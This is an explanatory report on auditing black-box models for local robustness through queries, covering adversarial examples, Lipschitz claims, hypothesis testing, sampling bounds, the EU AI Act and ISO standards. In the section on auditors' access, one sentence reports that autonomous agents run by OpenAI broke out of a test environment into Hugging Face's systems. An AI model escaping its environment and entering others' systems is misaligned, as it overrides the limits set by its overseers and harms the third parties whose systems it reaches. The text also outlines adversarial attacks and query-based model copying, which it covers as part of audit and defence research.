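# Auditing the Local Robustness of Black-Box AI Models with Queries

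## Local robustness and what an auditor can ask of a model

A machine-learning model is locally robust if small changes to an input change its output only a little. A credit-scoring model fails this standard if changing one answer on an application form moves a customer from the top of the scale to the bottom. An image classifier fails it if an imperceptible change to an image makes the classifier label the object as something else. An audit, which is a systematic evaluation of a system against criteria set in advance, can check for local robustness. Many auditors have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs to the model and read its outputs but can't see its code or internal values. An input together with its output is called a query.

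Queries cost time and money, so it matters how many of them a given conclusion takes. Two imaginary models make the counting concrete.

One example is a loan model that takes thirty yes/no features of an applicant, such as whether she owns her home or missed a payment last year, and returns a score from 0 to 1. There are 2^30 possible applicants, about 1.07 billion. The lender claims that changing any one feature moves the score by at most 0.1. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) calls this a robustness claim, meaning a statement that names the model, the behaviour that must hold, the conditions under which it must hold and the standard for judging it.

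The other is an image classifier for 32-by-32-pixel colour images, the format used in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset with ten classes. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 1, so an input is a list of 3,072 numbers. The classifier outputs a score for each class. The scores add up to 1, and the class with the highest score is the label.

### What counts as a small change

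The same change to an input can be large under one distance measure and tiny under another. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists three distances widely used for images: ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. A fourth, ℓ1, suits yes/no features.

| Distance | What it measures | Applicant with three changed features | Image with one value moved from 0 to 1 | Image with all 3,072 values moved by 1/255 |
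|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | How many entries changed | 3 | 1 | 3,072 |
| ℓ1 | Sum of the sizes of the changes | 3 | 1 | 12.05 |
| ℓ2 | Straight-line distance | 1.73 | 1 | 0.22 |
| ℓ∞ | Largest single change | 1 | 1 | 0.004 |

For the loan model, ℓ0 and ℓ1 agree, and ℓ∞ doesn't help because it equals 1 whether one feature changes or all thirty do. For images, the choice of distance matters a great deal. The change in the last column of the table is the largest by ℓ0 and the smallest by ℓ∞, and a person can't see it. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, so the finest step they can record is 1/255. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, infer that a classifier has no good reason to respond to anything finer. Carlini and Wagner decline to name a best distance because none matches human perception perfectly.

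The neighbourhood of an input is the set of all inputs within a stated distance of it, called the radius. An applicant's neighbourhood holds 31 applicants at radius 1, counting herself, 466 at radius 2 and 4,526 at radius 3. An auditor could query all 4,526 in an afternoon. If every value in an 8-bit image can go down one step, stay the same or go up one step, the neighbourhood holds 3^3,072 images, a number with 1,466 digits. If the inputs are real numbers rather than 8-bit values, the neighbourhood is infinite.

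### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that an accurate deep neural network may not keep its label throughout even a small neighbourhood of an image. Starting from a correctly classified image, they used optimisation to search for a very small change that would make the network choose a different label. The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. One network labelled all the altered photographs in their illustration as ostriches. They named such inputs adversarial examples.

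An adversarial example is an input that the model gets wrong even though it is very close to one the model gets right. A violation, by contrast, is a pair of nearby inputs whose outputs differ by more than the claim allows. If changing one feature moves a loan score from 0.62 to 0.41, the two inputs violate the lender's claim, and the auditor does not need to know which score is correct.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the large effect of invisible changes to the way small changes add up across many dimensions. Suppose a simple two-class classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability with the logistic function. If every value moves by 1/255, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, each move adds only 0.0004 to the sum. Together they add 1.2, enough to raise a probability of 0.40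 to 0.69. If the directions are random instead, the moves mostly cancel. The sum then typically shifts by about 0.02, which changes a probability of 0.40 by only about 0.005.

The linear explanation of adversarial examples is only a hypothesis about deep networks, because they are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are linear enough for the explanation to apply. As evidence, they offered a fast attack based on this idea, which changed a network's classification of a photograph by changing each pixel value by 0.007.

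### The Lipschitz condition

The lender's claim is an instance of a standard mathematical condition. A function f is c-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ c · ‖x − y‖₁

where ‖x − y‖₁ is the ℓ1 distance (other distances can take its place). The constant c is a speed limit on the output. The lender's claim says that the loan model is 0.1-Lipschitz, though this takes a moment to see, because the lender speaks of one changed feature and the formula of every pair of applicants. But anyone can get from one applicant to another by changing a single feature at a time. If no step moves the score by more than 0.1, three steps cannot move it by more than 0.3. Chakrabarty and Seshadhri (2012), in *Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids*, rely on the same one-step form. It leaves 30 × 2^29 pairs to worry about, some 16.1 billion.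 For applicants ten or more features apart the formula adds nothing, since scores only run from 0 to 1.

Limiting how much a model's score can change also limits when its label can change. Suppose the lender approves everyone who scores 0.5 or above, and an applicant scores 0.72. Under the claim, changing two features leaves her score at 0.52 or higher, so at least three would have to change for her to be rejected. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves a result of this type for neural networks, in which a Lipschitz bound rules out adversarial examples within a stated distance. The result uses a local bound, which only has to hold near the given input. Global bounds for a deep network can grow exponentially with its depth, even when the network's output changes fairly slowly around the inputs that matter.

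*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) uses the same condition to define fair treatment of individuals. The difference between how a classifier treats two people must not exceed the distance between them. What counts as fair therefore depends on how distance is measured, and Dwork and her colleagues wanted the measure to be public and open to dispute. Counting changed features is one such measure, and a debatable one, because it gives a bankruptcy the same weight as a change of phone number.

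### The ladder of access

What an auditor learns from a model depends on what comes back.

| Access | Who chooses the input | What one answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of past decisions | Nobody; the auditor takes what the records hold | One past applicant's features and the decision |
| Label queries | The auditor | "Approve" or "decline"; "cat" or "truck" |
| Score queries | The auditor | A loan score such as 0.62; ten class scores for an image |
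| Gradient queries | The auditor | For one class score, 3,072 slopes, one per colour value |
| Full weights | The auditor | Any output or internal value the auditor cares to compute |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes a law that gives auditors the lowest level of access. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, calls for audits on historical data and allows other test data only where the records are too few for a statistically significant result. Historical data is poorly suited to auditing local robustness. If 10,000 past applicants were drawn uniformly from the 1.07 billion possible ones, the auditor could expect to find one or two pairs that differ in exactly one feature. Real applicants are more alike than that, so real records would contain more such pairs, but the auditor could not choose which ones. With query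 access, the auditor needs only 31 queries to test an applicant and all thirty of her neighbours. Unlike queries, however, records show which applicants actually apply.

Labels are easy to disclose but give an auditor little information. Labels alone cannot refute the lender's claim, because any pattern of approvals could come from a model that gives 0.51 to everyone it approves and 0.49 to everyone it declines. With scores, the auditor can determine whether the claim holds for any pair they check. Some services disclose more than labels but not the full set of scores. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) studies attackers who see only the top label, and others who see the top label and its probability but nothing about the other classes.

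A gradient query returns how fast the output would rise or fall if each input value changed slightly. This makes sense for the image classifier, but the loan model's yes/no features can't change slightly. For that model, the counterpart of a slope is the difference between two neighbours' scores, which two score queries already provide. An auditor with the full weights can run the model on their own machines and compute everything that queries on the lower rungs return.

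In this report, black-box access includes both label and score queries, though usage varies. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, class a model's sampling probabilities as grey-box access, meaning limited access to its inner workings. This distinction is hard to apply to a loan model whose output is a score.

An auditor can choose queries in advance or as the answers arrive. Under a fixed, or non-adaptive, plan, the auditor chooses every query before seeing any answers. For example, the auditor might draw 500 applicants at random, copy each with one random feature flipped, and send all 1,000 inputs. Under an adaptive plan, each query depends on earlier answers. The auditor might score an applicant and her thirty neighbours, move to the neighbour whose score differs most, and repeat from there. Attackers work this way too; *Mitigating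 Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) models an adversary who queries adaptively up to a budget Q. An adaptive plan can concentrate queries where the model looks weak, while a fixed plan lets the auditor send all the queries at once and publish the plan beforehand.

### Why outsiders often have only queries

Many models run on the provider's computers, and customers and auditors can reach them only by sending inputs over the internet. The reasons Cen and Alur list for this limited access are the provider's concerns about trade secrets, personal data and security, and the auditor's shortage of money and expertise. Some auditors, such as journalists, never tell the company about the audit, so they can hardly ask for the model's weights. Queries also carry risks for the provider. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*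 that people have used queries to extract training data and to copy a model's abilities into another model.

Cen and Alur conclude that query access is the least an auditor should get. They compare it to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every component as well. Training data or source code alone would be a weak substitute, because the same data and procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, whereas a query tests the model in use. Whether query access is enough is disputed, and Casper and colleagues argue that it is insufficient for rigorous audits.

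Auditors are not assured even query access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says outside access to the most advanced systems is often limited to queries and dependent on the developer's discretion. In July 2026, autonomous agents run by OpenAI broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation was conducted by three researchers who worked in OpenAI's offices for six days and could not query the main model involved.

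### Refuting and proving

If the auditor can query the model and see its scores, two queries are enough to refute the lender's claim, provided they land on a pair of applicants that violates it. Anyone with the same access can repeat the queries and see the violation. Proving the claim is harder, because a million pairs may satisfy it and the next may not. For the loan model, the auditor could score every possible applicant, which would take about twelve and a half days at a thousand queries a second. Without that exhaustive check, good answers prove the claim only if the auditor can assume something about how the model behaves between the queried points. An exhaustive check is not feasible for the image classifier.

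Violations of local robustness are often hard to find by chance. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and found that deliberately chosen distortions averaging 0.058 per pixel made it misclassify every training image. Larger random noise, 0.1 per pixel, caused no errors, so an auditor who tested the network only with that noise would have found no violations. The researchers describe adversarial examples as sitting in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an input rarely hits.

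A clever search for inputs that break a model works better than adding random noise, but a search that finds none doesn't prove the model is robust. Carlini and Wagner explain that a successful attack gives an upper bound on a model's robustness, since it shows that the model breaks at that distance or sooner. A lower bound needs a proof, which is much harder to get. They tested defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5% and looked like one of the few strong defences available. They built better attacks and broke the distilled networks on 100% of the images they tried. They had full access to those networks, whereas an auditor with only queries has fewer ways to search and so has less reason to trust a search that finds nothing.

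## Choosing a robustness claim that queries can test

The lender's claim covers 16.1 billion pairs of neighbouring applicants, and a single bad pair makes it false. An auditor who can't check every pair will usually test a weaker claim. Several weaker claims are also called robustness, and a model can satisfy some of them while badly violating the lender's, as two invented loan models show.

Model A scores every applicant 0.2, except for one profile (one combination of the thirty answers) that it scores 0.9. Model B scores a profile 0.7 if its number of "yes" answers is odd and 0.2 if it is even, so half of all profiles get each score. The lender approves scores of 0.5 or above. Both models break the lender's limit, which allows the score to change by at most 0.1 per changed answer. Model A breaks it on 30 of the pairs of profiles that differ in one answer, and Model B breaks it on all of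 them.

### Four claims with one name

In the formulas below, f(x) is the score of applicant x, h(x) is the label ("approve" or "decline"), and ‖x − y‖₁ is again the number of features in which x and y differ.

The narrowest claim is about one given input. It states that nothing within radius r of x violates the limit:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ c · ‖x − y‖₁ for every y with ‖x − y‖₁ ≤ r

With c = 0.1 and r = 1, this is the lender's claim restricted to one applicant and her thirty neighbours, and 31 queries are enough to check it. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO, 2023) notes that people verify local properties like this one more often than global ones because they are easier to specify. But the guarantee doesn't extend to any other input. Model A passes for every profile except the odd one and its thirty neighbours, while Model B fails for every profile.

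Robust risk moves from one applicant to a population. It is the share of applicants, drawn from a stated distribution D, who have a label change somewhere in their neighbourhood:

R(h) = Pr over x from D [ h(y) ≠ h(x) for some y with ‖x − y‖₁ ≤ r ]

The claim is that the robust risk R(h) stays below a tolerance, such as 1%. An auditor who knows the correct answers can also count applicants for whom the model makes an error somewhere in the neighbourhood. When the auditor lacks those answers, a model can achieve a low robust risk by declining everyone, since its label then never changes. If D gives every profile the same weight and the radius is 1, Model A's robust risk is 31 in 2^30, or about one in 35 million, and Model B's is 100%.

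Noise sensitivity replaces "some neighbour" with a neighbour picked at random:

N(h) = Pr over x from D and a random small change from x to y [ h(y) ≠ h(x) ]

A random single-feature change alters Model A's output only if it starts or ends at the odd profile. Each case has probability 2^−30, so the noise sensitivity is 2^−29, about one in 537 million. Model B's noise sensitivity is again 100%.

For the loan model with single-feature changes, the robust risk is at most thirty times the noise sensitivity. This is because if an applicant has even one label-changing neighbour, a random change has at least a 1-in-30 chance of producing it. An 8-bit image has 3^3,072 neighbours even at the smallest radius, and the corresponding factor is so large that low noise sensitivity puts no useful limit on robust risk.

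Closeness to a Lipschitz function is a claim about scores instead of labels. It measures how much of the model someone would have to rewrite before the lender's claim held everywhere:

dist(f) = the minimum, over all c-Lipschitz functions g, of Pr over x from D [ f(x) ≠ g(x) ]

If every profile has equal weight, repairing Model A requires changing one score out of 2^30. For Model B, the profiles form 2^29 non-overlapping pairs that differ only in the first answer. Every pair breaks the claim, so any repair must change at least one score in each pair, or at least half of all scores. Changing half is enough, because lowering every 0.7 to 0.2 makes the score constant. An auditor can't find the size of the smallest repair with a modest number of queries, but a special tester, described below, can distinguish functions that satisfy the condition from those far from it. For continuous inputs, a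 more flexible limit called a modulus of continuity can replace the constant c.

| Claim | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| No violation within one change of a given applicant | Holds for all but 31 profiles | Fails for every profile |
| Robust risk of at most 1% | Passes (1 in 35 million) | Fails (100%) |
| Noise sensitivity of at most 1% | Passes (1 in 537 million) | Fails (100%) |
| At most 1% of scores need to change | Passes (1 in 1.07 billion) | Fails (50%) |
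| No violation anywhere | Fails | Fails |

Whether Model A should pass depends on who fills in the forms. If applicants answer honestly and few of them match the odd profile, the flaw hardly matters. But if they can write what they like, one person who discovers which answers get a loan approved can publish them, and then anyone can get a loan. The probability that a random applicant triggers the flaw is weak evidence of how often people looking for it will succeed.

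Claims about labels can also hide changes in the scores. Suppose the lender raised the approval threshold to 0.8. Model B would then decline everyone, and its robust risk and noise sensitivity would drop to zero, although changing any one feature would still move the score by 0.5.

### The audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur write any requirement of this kind as a function g of the model, and call a model f compliant if g(f) ≤ 0. For a noise-sensitivity claim with a 1% tolerance, g(f) is N(h) − 0.01. For the lender's full claim, g(f) is the largest value of |f(x) − f(y)| / ‖x − y‖₁ over all pairs, minus 0.1. This g(f) is 0.6 for Model A and 0.4 for Model B, so Model A is worse on this measure.

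The auditor then has to decide which of two hypotheses to presume, g(f) ≤ 0 or g(f) > 0. Statisticians call the presumed one the null hypothesis and reject it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption. If the auditor presumes compliance, the burden of proof falls on the auditor, and the provider has little reason to hand over evidence. Presuming non-compliance shifts the burden to the provider, which then has a strong reason to cooperate.

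Two rates describe how good a test is. The false positive rate is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and the true positive rate is the probability of rejecting it when it is false. The usual procedure is to cap the false positive rate, often at 5%, and then look for the test with the highest true positive rate. The cap protects providers from wrongful accusations under a presumption of compliance, whereas under a presumption of non-compliance it protects the public from models that pass when they shouldn't.

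This choice can reverse the verdict on the same model and the same answers. Suppose the claim is that noise sensitivity is at most 1%, and an auditor draws 100 random applicants, changes one random feature of each, and sees no label change. An auditor who presumed compliance has no evidence against it and reports that the model complies. An auditor who presumed non-compliance must check how likely this result would be if the model were just over the limit. At a noise sensitivity of 1%, 100 pairs in a row would show no label change 37% of the time, which is far above 5%. This auditor can't reject the presumption and reports that compliance has not been shown. The second auditor would need 299 such pairs to report compliance, by a calculation explained in the next section.

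More queries don't resolve the conflict if the claim allows no exceptions. Suppose an auditor sends a million random neighbouring pairs to Model A and reports a violation only after seeing one. This test never fails a compliant model, but it catches Model A only about 0.2% of the time. In the other 99.8% of audits, the answers are identical to those from a flawless model that outputs 0.2 for everyone. An auditor who presumes compliance will therefore almost always pass Model A, and one who presumes non-compliance has to fail the flawless model too. Adding a tolerance to the claim avoids this problem because the auditor no longer has to detect flaws as rare as Model A's.

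Querying all 2^30 profiles would also avoid it. But Cen and Alur point out in *AI Auditing and the Access Question* that an auditor who has queried every input has recovered the model's exact behaviour, assuming the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Providers worried about their intellectual property may therefore want a cap on queries.

The rules for New York's Local Law 144 call for enough data to make a bias audit "statistically significant", but they don't specify the null hypothesis, the presumption that the audit tests. Only a rejection of the null hypothesis can be statistically significant, so if auditors presume that a hiring tool complies, more data can't give them a significant confirmation that it does. Cen and Alur add that under this presumption, the rules give employers an incentive to release as little historical data as possible.

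### What to fix before the first query

An auditor who settles the details of a claim after seeing the model's answers can usually find a version that gives the desired result. ISO (2025), in a draft standard on statistical methods for neural networks, requires assessors to set the threshold for passing before the assessment and to justify it in writing. It makes sense to do the same for the other details of the claim, because changing any of them can turn a pass into a fail.

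The auditor first chooses a distance, which determines which inputs count as neighbours. If "owns a home" and "rents a home" are separate features, switching an applicant from one to the other changes two features, and changing only one produces a person who can't exist. The auditor has to decide whether to test such profiles. For images, some harmless changes aren't small under any of the usual distances. ISO's 2023 standard gives the example of a photograph of a car that should keep its label when rotated by up to 5 degrees. Such a rotation can change most pixel values, so a claim about it needs its own list of allowed changes.

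The radius matters just as much. At radius 1, Model A's robust risk is one in 35 million. At radius 15 it is 57%, because more than half of all profiles lie within fifteen changes of the odd profile. Fifteen changed answers is clearly too many to count as a small change, but there is no obvious cutoff between 1 and 15.

For noise sensitivity, the auditor also has to say how the random changes are drawn. Changing one feature always flips Model B's label, but changing exactly two never does, because an odd number of "yes" answers stays odd and an even number stays even. An auditor who tested only two-feature changes would give Model B a perfect score. The ISO draft requires assessors to test each kind of change separately where possible, and to test meaningful combinations.

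The input distribution is one of the assumptions that connect a test's evidence to its conclusion. Cen and Alur call these assumptions the model behind the test, and without them neither error rate is defined. Suppose Model A's odd profile has "no" for all thirty answers, and 5% of real applicants leave every box blank, which the system records as "no". Model A's robust risk is then at least 5% among real applicants, though it is still one in 35 million among all possible profiles. An auditor would find this by testing past applications, but almost certainly not by testing random profiles. Past applications, however, include few unusual people and few people like those who will apply once the lender enters a new market.

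The tolerance is partly an ethical choice. For a lender with a million applicants a year, a robust risk of 1% means 10,000 people whose decision would flip if some single answer were different. Many of them may be borderline cases, which any lender with a cut-off has. An auditor can exclude these by counting only label changes where the score also changes by more than 0.1.

The permitted error rates depend on how many tests the auditor plans to run. Cen and Alur warn that repeated audits invalidate the basic guarantees unless the auditor corrects for the repetition. If an auditor runs twenty independent tests on a compliant model, each with a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false accusation is 64%. They also note that choosing queries based on earlier answers can raise the true positive rate for the same false positive rate. The auditor can still decide in advance how earlier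 answers will determine later queries.

For the loan model, a claim with all these details might read: "For applicants drawn at random from last year's applications, changing one randomly chosen answer changes the decision at most 1% of the time. The auditor presumes the claim is false and accepts a 5% risk of passing a model that doesn't meet it."

### Small changes to text

Distance is hardest to define for text. Changed characters are easy to count, but the count is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Replacing one letter turns "the debt is not paid" into "the debt is now paid", while "the bank refused the loan" and "her credit application was unsuccessful" mean much the same thing but share no words. A language model should label the first two sentences differently, so a character-based Lipschitz condition would penalise correct behaviour.

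A robustness claim also needs a defined set of inputs. ISO's 2023 standard treats the set of valid English sentences as infinite and suggests describing such a domain by limits on its attributes, such as a maximum sentence length. An average over "all inputs" only makes sense once the auditor has chosen which texts to draw and how often.

Auditors can replace distance with a list of edits that shouldn't change the output. The ISO draft gives examples from a method called CheckList. A tester swaps neighbouring characters to imitate typos, or adds random web addresses to the end of social media posts, and checks whether the output stays the same. A message of 200 characters has at most 199 versions with one swap, so an auditor could query them all. Someone still needs to check the list by hand, because a swap can change the meaning of a message, for example by turning "trial" into "trail".

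Some edits should change the output, but only in one direction. In another of the draft's examples, the tester adds a positive phrase to the end of a text and checks that the model's confidence in a positive sentiment doesn't fall by more than a set amount. Testers may also use another AI system to generate the edits, including paraphrases of whole sentences. The claim then depends on how reliably the second system preserves meaning, and somebody has to audit that as well.

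### What the law and the standards require

The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI for credit assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Their security measures must, where appropriate, address adversarial examples. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but Article 15 does not require them to declare a level of robustness. It sets no distance, radius or tolerance, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

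These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, which would be the deadline for the loan model. Leaseurope, the European leasing federation, reports that high-risk systems embedded in products have until 2 August 2028, which would apply to an image classifier inside a medical device.

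The vagueness of Article 15 matters because providers who breach their obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A lender with Model A could cite the model's tiny robust risk as evidence of an appropriate level of robustness, while a regulator could cite the jump from 0.2 to 0.9 as evidence against it. Article 15 doesn't settle which is right. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a legal analysis by Nolte et al., identifies shortcomings in these provisions and a mismatch between their terms and those of machine-learning research.

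The ISO/IEC 24029 series is more specific about method. Part 1 (ISO, 2021) reviews existing ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 2, the 2023 standard, covers formal methods, which try to prove mathematically that a network has a property. Part 3 covers statistical methods and is the closest to what an auditor can do with queries. It was still a draft in April 2026, when it reached the stage that ISO calls "close of voting".

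The draft's measures include the share of test cases that fail after a specified change, which is close to noise sensitivity, and the probability of a violation, which the assessor compares with a "critical probability" set beforehand. The draft also acknowledges that statistical methods can find counterexamples but can't give the guarantees of a sound proof. For thresholds, it tells assessors to consider the task, the domain and existing good practice, but it doesn't suggest any numbers. A developer who sets no threshold at the start of the project may set one during development, after a baseline evaluation of performance, and so could choose one that the model already meets.

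Owotogbe and colleagues argue that neither the AI Act nor the voluntary risk-management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, specifies in operational terms how to audit robustness. They compiled 44 requirements for auditing frameworks from 74 earlier studies and a survey of 128 practitioners. One requirement is that auditors define the claim, the boundary of the system, the types of disturbance, the failure modes, the contexts of use, the assumptions and any justified exclusions. Another is practical guidance on choosing tests and thresholds.

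A framework could meet all 44 requirements and still leave the auditor to decide how many answers count as a small change, or whether 1% is too much. Of the practitioners' ratings, 81% expressed agreement with the requirements, but only 8% of those invited to the survey responded. The ratings measure whether the requirements seem relevant and practical. Owotogbe and colleagues have not yet evaluated how well the requirements work in real audits.

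## Estimating how often small random changes alter the output

Noise sensitivity is the easiest of the weaker claims to measure. The auditor draws an input from the chosen distribution, makes a small random change to it, queries the model on both versions, and notes whether the labels differ. For the loan model, the change might be flipping one randomly chosen answer. For the image classifier, it might be randomly shifting each of the 3,072 values up or down by no more than the radius. After m such pairs, the estimate is the share whose labels differ. The auditor needs only the labels and can send all 2m queries at once.

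### How many pairs

A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the estimate is likely to stray. If p is the true noise sensitivity, p̂ the estimate from m independent pairs and t the error the auditor will accept, then

Pr( |p̂ − p| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2mt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for m gives m = ln(40) / (2t²). For an error of at most 0.01, m is 18,445 pairs, or 36,890 queries, which take 37 seconds at a thousand queries a second. Because t is squared, making the error ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many queries.

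An auditor who only wants to show that the rate is below some limit can often use far fewer pairs. If the true rate is p, the chance that m pairs in a row show no change is (1 − p)^m. After m pairs with no change, the auditor can rule out, at 95% confidence, every p for which this chance is below 5%. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, the largest remaining p is about 3/m. For a limit of 1%, the exact calculation gives 299 pairs, the same number that the auditor who presumed non-compliance needed in the previous section. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

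One label change among the 299 pairs is enough to fail the model. An auditor who wants to allow one change needs 473 pairs, and one who wants to allow two needs 628. The auditor has to choose among these plans before testing, because adding pairs only after a failure gives a bad model extra chances to pass.

Neither formula contains the number of input features, because each pair yields a single yes or no however large the inputs are, and the distribution of the number of yeses depends only on m and p. A poll of a thousand random voters is about as accurate in India as in Iceland for the same reason. The pairs must be independent and come from the stated distribution. The model must also give the same answer whenever it gets the same input, since a model with random outputs can change its label even when the input stays the same.

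An error of 0.01 is useless if the true rate is one in a million. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2019), in *Approximating the noise sensitivity of a monotone Boolean function*, state that plain sampling needs on the order of 1/(p·ε²) pairs to estimate a true rate p with a relative error of ε. Getting within 10% of the true rate requires seeing about 400 label changes, which takes about 400 million pairs if the rate is one in a million.

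### One input or a whole population

Noise sensitivity is the average of p(x) over the population, where p(x) is the probability that a random perturbation changes the label of input x. It doesn't measure how p(x) varies between inputs. For example, an image classifier has a noise sensitivity of 1% if every image has a 1% chance of changing label, but also if 1 image in 100 always changes label and the rest never do.

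This affects how an auditor should divide a budget. Suppose the auditor draws n inputs and tries k random changes on each, at a cost of n(k + 1) queries, because one query of the original serves all k comparisons. The variance of the estimated noise sensitivity is

(1/n) · (V + W/k)

where V is the variance of p(x) between inputs and W is the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)), the randomness that remains within each input. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when k is about √(W/V).

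Suppose small random changes alter the output 10% of the time for one image in ten and never for the others. Then V is 0.0009, W is 0.009 and the best k is about 3. With 40,000 queries, making three changes to each of 10,000 images gives a typical error of 0.06 percentage points, compared with 0.16 for 99 changes to each of 400 images. The auditor won't know V and W in advance, but one change per input is a safe default because it never needs more than twice as many queries as the best split to reach the same error.

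An auditor who cares about one particular input should use every query on that input. If 299 random changes to one image all leave its label unchanged, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such changes would alter the label, though the other images remain untested.

Some guarantees cover both levels at once. They belong to a family called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. A PAC guarantee holds up to a stated tolerance, with high probability over the auditor's random draws. The 299-pair result is a simple example. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) deals with control systems subject to random disturbances. It uses two tolerances, α₁ and α₂, and requires that at least a share 1 − α₁ of the system's states each be safe with probability at least 1 − α₂.

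The key step also applies to classifiers. If more than a share α₁ of inputs had a rate above α₂, those inputs alone would push the average above α₁ × α₂. So 299 clean pairs, which show that the average is below 1%, also show that at most 10% of inputs have a rate above 10%. To show that at most 1% of inputs have a rate above 1%, the auditor needs 29,956 clean pairs, enough to show that the average is below one in 10,000.

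The same sampling can estimate robust risk if the auditor can determine whether the label changes anywhere in a given input's neighbourhood. For the loan model at radius 1, this takes 31 queries per applicant. If none of 299 random applicants has a neighbour with a different label, the auditor has shown with 9,269 queries that the robust risk is below 1%. Using noise sensitivity instead would take about twice as many queries, because robust risk can be thirty times as large as noise sensitivity and the auditor would need 8,986 pairs with no label change.

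*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (Blohm, Indri and colleagues, 2025) builds a general method on this idea. The method draws a random sample large enough to hit every sufficiently probable region of a certain kind, then passes each sampled input to a "local robustness oracle", a procedure that decides whether the input is robust. The required sample size doesn't depend on the input dimension, the number of classes or the learning algorithm. In the paper's experiments, the method characterised robustness better than existing sampling approaches and scaled better than formal proofs.

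However, no practical number of queries can replace the oracle for an image with 3^3,072 neighbours unless the auditor assumes something about the classifier. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) counts inputs and queries separately. About 1/ε² inputs are enough for an error of ε, but the number of queries needed at each input depends on the type of model and the neighbourhood, and in some cases no number is enough. The paper therefore also defines a tolerant version, in which the estimate may fall anywhere between the robust risks for two different neighbourhoods, give or take ε.

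### Rare changes

Suppose one in a trillion random perturbations of an image changes its label. Plain sampling would need a trillion queries on average to find one, which would take about 32 years at a thousand queries a second. Multilevel splitting reaches such rare events in stages. Physicists used it in the 1950s to study particles passing through barriers, and Webb, Rainforth and colleagues adapted it to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018).

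The method needs scores. For each perturbed image, the auditor computes a margin, which is the highest score of any other class minus the score of the original label. The margin is negative as long as the label holds and reaches zero when it changes. With the settings Webb and colleagues used in their first experiment, the procedure goes like this:

1. Draw 10,000 random perturbations of the image and compute their margins.
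2. Keep the tenth with the highest margins, and make the lowest of these the cut-off.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again. Then try 1,000 small random moves on each copy, undoing any move that leaves the neighbourhood or drops below the cut-off.
4. Repeat from step 2 with a higher cut-off, until at least a tenth of the perturbations change the label.

Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1, so an event with probability one in a trillion takes about twelve rounds. A round takes up to 10 million queries, nearly all of them in step 3. The total can reach around 120 million queries, or a day and a half at a thousand queries a second. The method is wasteful for common events. If one perturbation in a thousand changes the label, a few thousand queries of plain sampling are enough to detect this.

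Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal verification had shown that, of 500 claims about this network, 172 were false and 328 were true. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Plain sampling, with 10 billion samples per claim, missed the violations for eight of the false claims. It also took about three minutes per claim, while splitting took three seconds.

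They then tested image classifiers, including one with about two million parameters. Wherever violations were common enough for plain sampling to work, the two methods agreed closely. The multi-round method needed more random moves per round for colour images from CIFAR-10 than for handwritten digits, which have about a quarter as many input values. So a higher input dimension can mean more queries here, even though the dimension doesn't appear in Hoeffding's inequality.

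Splitting also depends on scores that rise on the way to a violation. Model A from the previous section scores every profile 0.2 except one, so every sample ties and the method can't tell which samples are closer to a violation. The same problem arises when the model returns only labels. Any violation the method finds is real, but its probability estimates have no guarantee like Hoeffding's, because 1,000 random moves may not be enough to spread the copies properly. Webb and colleagues also stop the search and report zero once the estimate drops below a floor. They advise caution when an adversary chooses the inputs, because the violations may lie in a region whose probability is below that floor.

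Running the method on every input in a large sample would take many queries. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses fewer by trying a modest number of random changes on every sampled input and running splitting on only some of those inputs. It then fits a linear model that predicts an input's risk from its margins, and applies that model to the whole sample. The resulting population estimate is unreliable if the linear model fits poorly.

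### The Active Fourier Auditor

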